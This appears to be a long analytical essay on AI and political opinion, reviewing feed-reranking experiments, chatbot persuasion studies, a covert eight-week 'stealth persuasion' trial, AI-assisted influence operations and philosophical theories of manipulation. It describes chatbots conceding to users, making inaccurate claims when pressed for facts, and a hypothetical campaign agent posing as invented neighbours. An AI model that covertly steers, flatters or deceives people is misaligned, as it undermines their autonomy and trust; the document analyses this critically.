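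Party loyalty was harder to shift than views on issues. Neither direction of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment changed which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

### How people feel about opponents

The most consistent improvements are in people's feelings, and they are small. In Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 1,256 people used X for ten days during the 2024 campaign while a language model checked political posts in their feeds for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The model classified a post as hostile if it had at least four.

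The software left each person's feed unchanged for three days, then either pushed hostile posts far down the feed or added extra ones that suited the person's politics. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Anger and sadness followed the same pattern during the week, but these effects had faded by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Neither version was designed to show people more of the other side's arguments.

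Stray and colleagues found a similar effect over a much longer period. Across their five algorithms, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. They compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own side. Two algorithms had statistically significant effects individually, the one that added news and the one that moved reasonable posts up and outrage down. Empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly, and people rated their experience of the networks slightly worse. They most disliked the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes, which come closest to the two-sided agent.

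On Stray and colleagues' full index, the improvement was 0.027 standard deviations, which barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a study with ten main outcomes. It is also tiny; most of the estimates that Nyhan and colleagues reported as null were within 0.03 of zero. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team behind the ranking experiment says that the Meta studies probably found nothing because they tested different changes, such as showing more content from the other side rather than more bridging content from it. The team also expects larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, on phones as well as computers, because politicians and journalists would then adapt what they post. That is plausible, but an experiment on scattered volunteers can't test it.

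Together with Piccardi and colleagues' result, this suggests that people's feelings depend more on how hostile a post is than on which side it comes from. The two-sided agent might therefore do some good if it picked arguments free of contempt, and would probably do less good if it passed on whatever the other side was posting.

### How common are echo chambers?

Nyhan and colleagues measured how isolated people are from opposing views using data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States, which is far better evidence than surveys that ask people what they read. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from the other side. While 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, 23.1% got less than a quarter from them.

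Isolation on this scale is less common than popular accounts imply, but one in five users is still more than 45 million of the about 231 million people in the country who used Facebook every month. Most other users didn't see an even mix of views either, since only about a third of all users got at least a quarter of their content from the other side.

Levy found that Facebook's software showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even after they had subscribed to the opposing outlets. The news people read through Facebook was also more partisan than the news they read elsewhere online. Among people who did both, 27% read news through Facebook that was on average more conservative than the *Wall Street Journal* or more liberal than the *New York Times*, compared with 11% for their other online news. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google's search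 engine and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, so Facebook may not be typical.

These figures all describe bubbles in Nguyen's sense, because they record which sources appear in a feed, not whether readers trust those sources. They don't show how many opponents of a housing plan would take the two-sided agent's posts as the company intends.

### Do chatbots build private ones?

A chatbot that agrees with its user could isolate them more thoroughly than a feed does, because nobody else takes part in the conversation. The studies described earlier mostly examined how far a chatbot adapts to its user, not how it affects them, and the researchers often invented the users.

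In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how much people and a chatbot shifted each other's positions. Each of the 266 participants considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement written by a language model. Others debated a chatbot that took its own position, and in some of these debates the chatbot also had information about the person's background and attitudes. People's opinions hardly changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had the personal information. Either side was most likely to shift when the participant told a personal story.

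So far the evidence shows that chatbots give way to users, but not that a chatbot's agreement makes people more extreme. A single conversation couldn't show much about the effects of months of agreement. But giving way is a practical problem for using chatbots to expose people to other views. Suppose the two-sided agent held conversations instead of posting. If an opponent of the plan described how crowded their daughter's classroom already was, the agent might concede the point about schools, then the one about traffic, until it was no longer making the other side's case. The company would have to check what the agent was arguing at the end of a conversation as well as at the start.

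### Results or access to reasons?

If the company defends the two-sided agent by its results, it can't promise much. The experiments suggest that residents might feel a degree or two warmer towards each other on a 100-degree scale, and that their views on the plan probably wouldn't change, though some might harden. The company would also struggle to explain why it uses arguments at all, because Piccardi and colleagues got an effect at least as large by hiding hostile posts. If it cared only about warmth, it would even have a motive to weaken the arguments whenever the strongest case against the plan annoyed supporters and a weak one left them feeling friendly.

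The alternative view is that people about to make a decision have an interest in knowing the reasons that bear on it, whatever they decide. On that view, Levy's finding that people disliked the other party less but kept their opinions looks like a modest success. Even a hardening of opinion is ambiguous, because one Republican in Bail and colleagues' study might have considered the liberal case and found it weak, while another might have been too irritated to consider it, and both would move the same distance on a seven-point scale.

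This defence seems sounder, but it also depends on facts. The reasons have to reach people, and in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment less than half of the space taken from like-minded sources went to the other side. The posts have to contain reasons, which a politician's jibe may not. People also have to understand those reasons, and the evidence is thinnest on this point. Bad results can count against exposure even on this view. If a company's AI account taught opponents of the plan to dismiss every argument for it as corporate propaganda, they would have less access to reasons than before.

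The defence is harder to make for the other two agents. To claim that the one-sided agent improves access, the company would have to show that opponents have heard less than supporters. The campaign agent may also bring opponents true arguments that are new to them. But it keeps an argument only if support rose when the argument went out, so the arguments residents get to consider depend on poll results.

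The aim of giving residents access to reasons may also justify less than the company wants to do. A library gives people access to books without sending them books they didn't request. About half of the people in Levy's experiment accepted an offer of new outlets without being paid to, and the offers led people to visit news sites that did not match their politics. For residents like them, the company could offer the other side's argument and let them choose whether to open it. Putting it into feeds unasked would mainly affect residents who would have declined the offer, some of whom may have heard the least from the other side.

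## How far can AI agents move public opinion?

Changing what people see in their feeds has had little effect on their opinions. Chatbots instructed to change people's minds have a much larger effect, at least when researchers pay people to talk to them. How we judge the campaign agent depends partly on whether this effect carries over to ordinary life, since much of the alarm about steering is based on the assumption that it works.

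### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

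In the average condition, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. This is the average shift on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Conversation seems to make arguments more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them 41% further. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so this isn't settled. The two studies agree more closely on tailoring a message to its recipient. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from it, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.43 points on top of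 a baseline of 8.5. These results give little support to the fear that AI will sway people by targeting their individual weaknesses, and the campaign agent probably loses little by sending everyone the same arguments.

Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models and made a small one roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The campaign agent also chooses messages by how well they persuade, but its method is cruder because it can measure their success only through a weekly poll.

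The instruction most effective at persuading people was to use a lot of facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than either. Across the experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

But many of those claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, using software they had checked against professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to use facts. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

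The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The assumption that the campaign agent sends only true arguments was therefore generous. Its operators measure support, not accuracy, so false claims would probably accumulate unless someone checked for them. Checking might make the agent only slightly less persuasive, but nothing in its objective rewards checking.

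### Voters, champion debaters and canvassers

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how participants in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model was instructed to stay respectful and factual. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 American participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

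On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. According to Waldron, the larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others.

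The American figures may be lower because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. Consistent with that explanation, Vargiu and Nai report that the effects reached double digits when the team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. A local vote on apartment buildings is more like that measure than like a presidential election.

None of this shows that AI is more persuasive than a good human advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this by comparing AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues together, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had previously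 held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The tool showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours with it, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, which cut its advantage to 0.0 points. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. So the AI had been winning because it wrote more, as the results on factual claims would suggest, and it showed no special psychological skill.

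This makes it hard to classify what the AI does. Each of the 37 claims could count as rational persuasion on its own, but few people could inspect all of them in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They also could not tell which claims were wrong. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

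Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 of these people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign trying to influence a vote would therefore do best to talk to people shortly before it.

### Eight weeks of stealth

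In all of these experiments, people agreed to discuss politics and the researchers made sure that they did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a company quietly tells its chatbot to promote a position to people who are using it for other things. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. They registered their planned analysis before collecting any results.

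The topic was universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers expected opinions on it to be easy to move because politicians rarely discuss it and it has supporters in both parties. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of the policy. It was told to add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, when a related subject such as jobs, taxes or automation came up. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, each of the 632 people in one of these groups had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

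| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words about the policy per conversation | 54 | 212 |

A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average, here about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to a position beyond 64% of it, while a shift of 0.034 would move them to a position beyond just over 51%.

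The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the full opinion measure. On the hypothetical ballot, it isn't distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7.

### Why stealth did so much worse

One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had reached only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the home page for everyone. Even then, 40% never encountered the message.

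We can correct for this by dividing 0.034 by 0.51, because being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The result is an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, which is double the original estimate but still a fifth of the overt effect.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas a stealth message might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a stealth message within a day of that survey, the corrected estimate is 0.14. It drops to 0.09 if the window is a week. The 0.14 figure is rough because those people may differ from the others in other ways.

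The remaining gap presumably reflects the difference between a passing remark and an argument. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many stealth messages as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A chatbot can't easily make its remarks longer or more frequent without revealing that it is trying to persuade. The stealth group was already slightly more likely than the control group to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

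Velez and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments probably overstate the danger. They note that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. They argue that a company will struggle to persuade people both covertly and effectively. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about their own results, since it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a machine.

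The gap may also mean that the field experiment was too weak a test of persuasion. The chatbot had not been trained to persuade, participants had used it for only a month before the persuasion began, and they had been warned that they might encounter persuasive content. A smaller test in the same project had a more worrying result. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to be balanced or to present social media favourably. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So slanted answers can change opinions once users are talking about the subject.

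The field experiment is clearly the better guide for a company that wants its chatbot to promote an unrelated policy. The laboratory results are more relevant when people raise the subject themselves, which may happen more often as they start asking chatbots how to vote. They are also more relevant to campaigns that can start the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

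The campaign agent doesn't quite match either kind of experiment. It can post about housing every day without waiting for an opening, but residents can scroll past its posts, as they do with advertisements. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But unlike most advertisements, the agent poses as several hundred neighbours, and none of these experiments tested whether an apparent crowd is more persuasive than one person.

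### What real operations have done

Actual influence operations have so far used AI mostly for office work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be those employees' own research, although the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

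The people running one influence operation used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In these reports they claimed successes, including getting news outlets to pick up false stories. Such claims are weak evidence of influence, because propagandists have a motive to exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI still rated the operation Category 5, a level it had not given any operation it had previously disrupted.

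The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used them to place nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). The invented journalists resemble the campaign agent's invented neighbours, except that they had to get past editors before reaching readers.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. In August, OpenAI described an elaborate Russian campaign that included a website of copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences.

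In these cases, people ran the campaigns and automated parts of them. There is no clear public evidence that a fully autonomous swarm, the kind Schroeder and colleagues warn about, has operated at scale. This is only mildly reassuring, because a swarm that worked well would also be the hardest to find. OpenAI can see what people do with its own models, but not what they do with open-source models on their own computers, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a small open-source model can be made highly persuasive.

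Changing what people talk about is another kind of success, and counting changed opinions may miss it. Levy's model shows how this could matter. After reading a good article, the opponent of the housing plan held beliefs of −1 about schools and 0.5 about rents, with weights of 0.9 for schools and 0.1 for rents. Suppose several hundred accounts then talk only about rents until the weights become 0.3 for schools and 0.7 for rents. The opponent's opinion rises from −0.85 to 0.05, which is just in favour, although their beliefs about what the plan would do have not changed. A survey that asked only whether people expected lower rents would find no effect.

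### Small effects and close votes

A tiny average effect can decide a close vote. Suppose 100,000 residents are going to vote on a plan that is about to lose by 50,400 to 49,600. If a campaign converts 1% of the plan's opponents, 504 people switch sides and the plan wins by 208 votes. Each convert shifts the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If the plan had been losing by 55,000 to 45,000, the same success rate would have narrowed the margin, but the plan would still have lost.

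This uses the field experiment's best estimate for the ballot question, though the true effect might be zero. It also assumes the campaign reaches every opponent and nobody campaigns on the other side. If both sides ran equally good campaigns, their effects could largely cancel out, but a side with more money or better software would keep some advantage. Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close election.

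A one-point effect would also be very hard to detect, even for the people causing it. If the campaign group polls 1,000 residents a week, chance alone will often make the result differ by two or three points from the previous week's. The software would keep many messages that had only coincided with a lucky sample and discard some that worked. The group might never learn whether it had changed the outcome, and the losing side couldn't prove that it had.

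### Is a failed attempt still wrong?

Suppose the campaign agent runs for two months, converts almost nobody, and the plan loses by ten points. People in the city can still reasonably object, just as they object to a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, because the group started without knowing the vote would be lopsided and so risked deciding a close one by deception. Someone who judges actions only by their results, though, might see little to object to in the campaign.

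Another complaint doesn't depend on the vote. A resident may have spent an evening explaining to an invented neighbour why they were worried about their daughter's school. The group deceived that resident about whom they were talking to, whether or not the resident changed their mind.

If the campaign agent changes nobody's vote, the losing side can't complain that the campaign took the decision away from them, and there is less reason to restrict political speech to prevent another attempt. But small effects alone don't excuse the agent. The measured benefits of showing people opposing views are also small, so the same reasoning would leave very little to justify the agent that presents both sides.

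The size of an effect is a poor guide to how wrong it is to steer people. In the field experiment, the chatbot that argued openly moved the hypothetical ballot by 21 points, and the covert one moved it by about 1 point. Both chatbots steered people, since the researchers had chosen the direction in advance. An open campaign that only one side could afford might give that side far too much power. But most people would be angrier to learn that their everyday assistant had been slipping in political remarks for eight weeks, even before they knew whether it had worked.

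## When is changing someone's mind manipulation?

A covert campaign that changes no votes can still anger people, so part of what they object to must be how it tries to influence them. The usual complaint is that it is manipulative. Most people would readily say this of the campaign agent, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and what the group would have to change depends on the definition. Under some definitions, labelling the invented neighbours would remove most of the problem, while under others the agent would still be manipulating people even if every account were labelled and every argument were true.

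### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not and could not easily notice. This definition fits a feed that has learned when someone is most likely to give in to an advertisement. But a lot of manipulation is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss. Klenk (2024), in *Generative AI and manipulation*, mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know what the agent is doing. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if influence stops being manipulation once people can see it, the obvious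 remedy is to train victims to look harder, when it would be fairer to regulate the perpetrators.

It is also unclear what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Residents who argue with the campaign agent's accounts know that somebody is trying to win them over, but they don't know who. If hiding the source is enough, the agent manipulates them. If hiding how posts are selected is also enough, the company's two agents may manipulate residents too, because residents can't tell from a label with the company's name that software chose the post by guessing which side they were on.

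Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery, which includes deception but isn't limited to it. In a version Noggle defended in 1996, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Manipulators try to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The campaign agent gives residents the false belief that hundreds of their neighbours support the plan. It may also distort their attention without saying anything false, by talking only about rents.

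According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view disagree about whose standard counts. Some think the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others think it must really be faulty. Suppose the campaign's organisers sincerely believe the plan is good. By their own standard, they are tricking residents about the neighbours but not about the plan. To apply an objective standard, we would have to know whether the plan is good, which is what the city is arguing about.

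Nagging and peer pressure are also a problem for this view, since they work by making it unpleasant to refuse and need not trick anyone. Faden, Beauchamp and King, who wrote an influential book on informed consent, describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The doctor has neither convinced nor forced the patient, and they call this manipulation. But manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. Misdirection like a magician's involves none, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate. The campaign agent may exert some pressure, since few people like to feel they are the last holdout on their street. The company's single labelled account exerts almost none, and anyone can mute it.

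Noggle has since proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads a person to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this account of pressure will convince people. A parent who buys a phone for a nagging teenager may have correctly judged that buying it is better than enduring another month of nagging. The parent has made no mistake, but the nagging still looks manipulative.

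### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's account starts from cases in which nobody meant to trick anyone. For example, online shops often use software that shows customers different versions of a page and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The winning version may make a subscription so tiring to cancel that people give up, even though the owner only wanted sales and may never have looked at the design. Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect and the method was not chosen with the aim of revealing reasons to the person. Klenk first called this carelessness but now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan carefully and are careless only about reasons.

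The campaign agent selects its messages in almost the same way. Some of the arguments it keeps may be excellent, but it doesn't keep them for their quality. On Klenk's view, the agent would therefore still be manipulative if the group labelled every account, even though the labels would remove the false belief about neighbours and much of the pressure.

The two-sided agent passes this test, because the company chose its posts to help residents understand the other side's reasons. The one-sided agent is harder to judge. Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. If supporters already hear objections every day, a system with that aim might have skipped them too. But if the company left out the objections for fear that supporters would change their minds, a system meant to reveal reasons would have included them, and that difference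 is a sign of manipulation.

This account also has counterexamples. It seems to make dressing smartly for a job interview manipulative, because people do it to make an impression and one day's clothes reveal little about how well they would do the job. Klenk accepts that the idea of revealing reasons needs more detail, and that the account might class all generative AI as manipulative, which would make the label useless.

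Faced with so many counterexamples, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has a strict definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we call influence "manipulation" when it resembles operating a person like a machine. Features that strengthen the resemblance include exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, concealing the method, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation, but none of them is necessary. The campaign agent has most of these features and the two-sided agent has few. The one-sided agent falls somewhere between them, and no sharp line determines whether it is manipulative.

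This fits most people's likely reactions to the three agents, but it makes "manipulation" less useful as a criticism. Cohen says that soothing someone's insecurities to help a conversation along is manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, also doubts that a precise definition is possible but thinks an approximate one is enough for a law. The philosopher Anne Barnhill recommends finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. The campaign agent has at least two such features: its neighbours are invented, and it chooses arguments by their effect on the polls. The one-sided agent's only such feature is its choice of audience.

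### What makes it wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more common view is that manipulation usually counts against an action, although something more important can outweigh it.

Manipulation often harms people, and the harm makes it worse. But harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong, because people also object to being manipulated for their own good. If the housing plan did lower rents, a renter whom the campaign agent had fooled into voting for it might be better off and still have a complaint.

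The usual explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy, but some cases are hard to fit to this. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back, and a friend uses a guilt trip to stop her. The friend is helping her carry out her own decision, yet it would have been better to do so without manipulating her. A defender of the autonomy explanation could say that the guilt trip reduces her autonomy for the moment but protects it in the long run, which would explain why it is both regrettable and justified.

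The philosopher Sarah Buss has a more basic objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that manipulation doesn't take away anyone's ability to choose, and normally depends on the target making a choice. She also denies that an autonomous person would want a life free of manipulation, because so much valuable human contact includes it. Her main example is romance, in which people do a lot to make themselves seem attractive.

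Defenders of autonomy can reply that a person needs more than the ability to choose. Someone with false information may reason well and still fail to get what they want. Suppose a resident has no strong view on housing and decides to support whatever most of the neighbours seem to want. The resident is still free to vote either way, but the campaign agent has defeated the purpose of the vote by inventing many of those neighbours. This reply seems right about invented neighbours, though it shows less about true arguments. As for romance, defenders can say that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would accept it. People on a date also generally know that the other person is trying to make an impression.

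Massimo Renzo agrees with Buss that manipulated people keep their capacity to reason, and argues that manipulation is wrong because manipulators exploit that capacity for their own ends, treating a person's reasoning as a mere means. The campaign agent needs residents to think about what they read. Its weekly poll shows which thoughts lead to a yes, and the software then tries to produce more of them. Renzo applies the same criticism to manipulation for someone's benefit, because the manipulator still imposes an end instead of leaving the person free to decide whether and how to pursue it. For Renzo, manipulators intend people to respond badly to the reasons they have, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. A resident who has good grounds to support the plan but supports it because of an imaginary crowd would be doing the right thing for the wrong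 reason.

Sophie Gibert thinks that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so philosophers who look for a wrong peculiar to manipulation won't find one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who holds this view must find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and must have independent grounds for thinking the right exists. This is easy for the campaign agent, which lies about who it is, because people plausibly have a right not to be lied to about that. The one-sided agent tells no lies and makes no threats, so its critics would have to show that the company owes both sides equal treatment.

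Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. A company that hosts a city's discussion is in some ways like the chair of a debate, whom people expect to be neutral, as they don't expect a campaign group to be. If Greenspan is right, targeting opponents could be worse when the company does it than when an openly partisan group does.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

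In most of these accounts, a manipulator intends something. The campaign group intends to win, but software writes and selects its messages. Suppose support rises after posts hinting that opponents look down on renters, so the software writes more of them, and nobody in the group reads them. The posts shame people into agreeing, though no human decided to shame anyone.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers whose intention might count in cases like this. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation can have intentions of its own, and even if it can, its carefully controlled statements would be poor evidence of them. Each employee may be unable to foresee a result that the organisation as a whole could have foreseen. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is even more controversial.

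One could drop the requirement. Graff discusses a proposal by Pepp and colleagues that something manipulates a person only if it happened partly because it tends to influence people in that way. In one of Graff's examples, Alice feels dissatisfied with her life after looking at photos of her friends' parties. If a friend happens to invite her to a concert at that moment, he isn't manipulating her, because he would have sent the same message anyway. But if her feed shows her a concert advertisement because people in her state tend to click on it, the advertisement meets the condition.

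The shaming posts meet this condition too, but so does every post from the two-sided agent, whose software chooses posts because they tend to help people understand an argument. The proposal gives only a necessary condition, so we still need to say which kinds of influence are bad. Graff adds that we often can't explain why a complex learning system produced a particular result.

Graff instead treats the problem as a form of negligence, whether or not it counts as manipulation. On this view, online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could have refrained. This seems the most sensible way to hold the campaign group responsible, because anyone who rewards software only for raising support should expect it to find methods such as shame. But the standard is based on autonomy, so its defenders still have to answer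 Buss.

*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, takes a similar approach to deception. It treats intent as impossible to determine from a transcript, so it defines deception as a material misrepresentation, judged against the facts supplied for the audit. This includes false claims about the system's identity. An AI agent's account that claimed to belong to a parent on Elm Street would fail the audit even if nobody had meant to deceive. This definition is practical, but it mainly tests what a system tells people, and the campaign agent can also mislead them by leaving things out.

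### A stricter standard for AI

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people do. People tolerate a lot of mild deception from one another, such as a lawyer professing confidence in a client she doubts, or a carmaker advertising its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks the damage is manageable because people expect such behaviour and have roughly equal abilities, so nobody can exploit the rest too badly.

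AI may remove these protections because it can write individual messages to millions of people, imitate a crowd, and perhaps learn to mislead very effectively without breaking ordinary rules of honesty. Tarsney also quotes an argument by Evans and colleagues that strict rules may be easier to enforce on AI than on people, because we can monitor it more closely and have less reason to protect its freedom to lie.

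The experiments on persuasion partly support this. Champion debaters lost to an AI that made more claims than people could check, so the contest was unequal. But the stealth chatbot had only a tiny effect, which suggests that the danger depends a lot on whether people give the AI their attention.

Tarsney's stricter standard imagines a person in "semi-ideal conditions", who has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone further from the belief they would endorse about the question in those conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option they would consider worse, in those conditions, than the one they would have chosen without the statement.

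Suppose a resident thinks there is a 40% chance that the plan will lower rents, but would say 60% after studying all the evidence. A post that lowers their estimate to 30% or raises it to 90% is deceptive, because it leaves them 30 points from the informed answer instead of 20. A post that raises their estimate to 70% is not deceptive, because it leaves them only 10 points away.

An AI can violate this standard without intending to and without saying anything false. The person's own informed judgement sets the standard, so a company or regulator does not decide what people ought to believe. Tarsney wants to rule out, for example, an AI that conceals evidence of vaccine side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Researchers could estimate people's informed judgement by giving a sample of them the evidence and time to think.

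Tarsney judges an agent by the outcome, so whether it counts as deceptive depends on the question. The campaign agent is clearly deceptive about how many neighbours support the plan. But if most residents would support the plan after careful study, the agent's arguments may not be deceptive about the plan itself, regardless of how the software picked those arguments. Klenk would still call the agent manipulative, because Klenk judges how it chose its method.

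The standard can count a two-sided agent's posts as deceptive. Some opponents of the plan would still oppose it after studying everything. If a post with the best argument for the plan makes them waver, it has moved them away from their informed view. It is odd to call a fair presentation of the other side deceptive, which suggests that we should judge a whole course of exposure rather than each post on its own.

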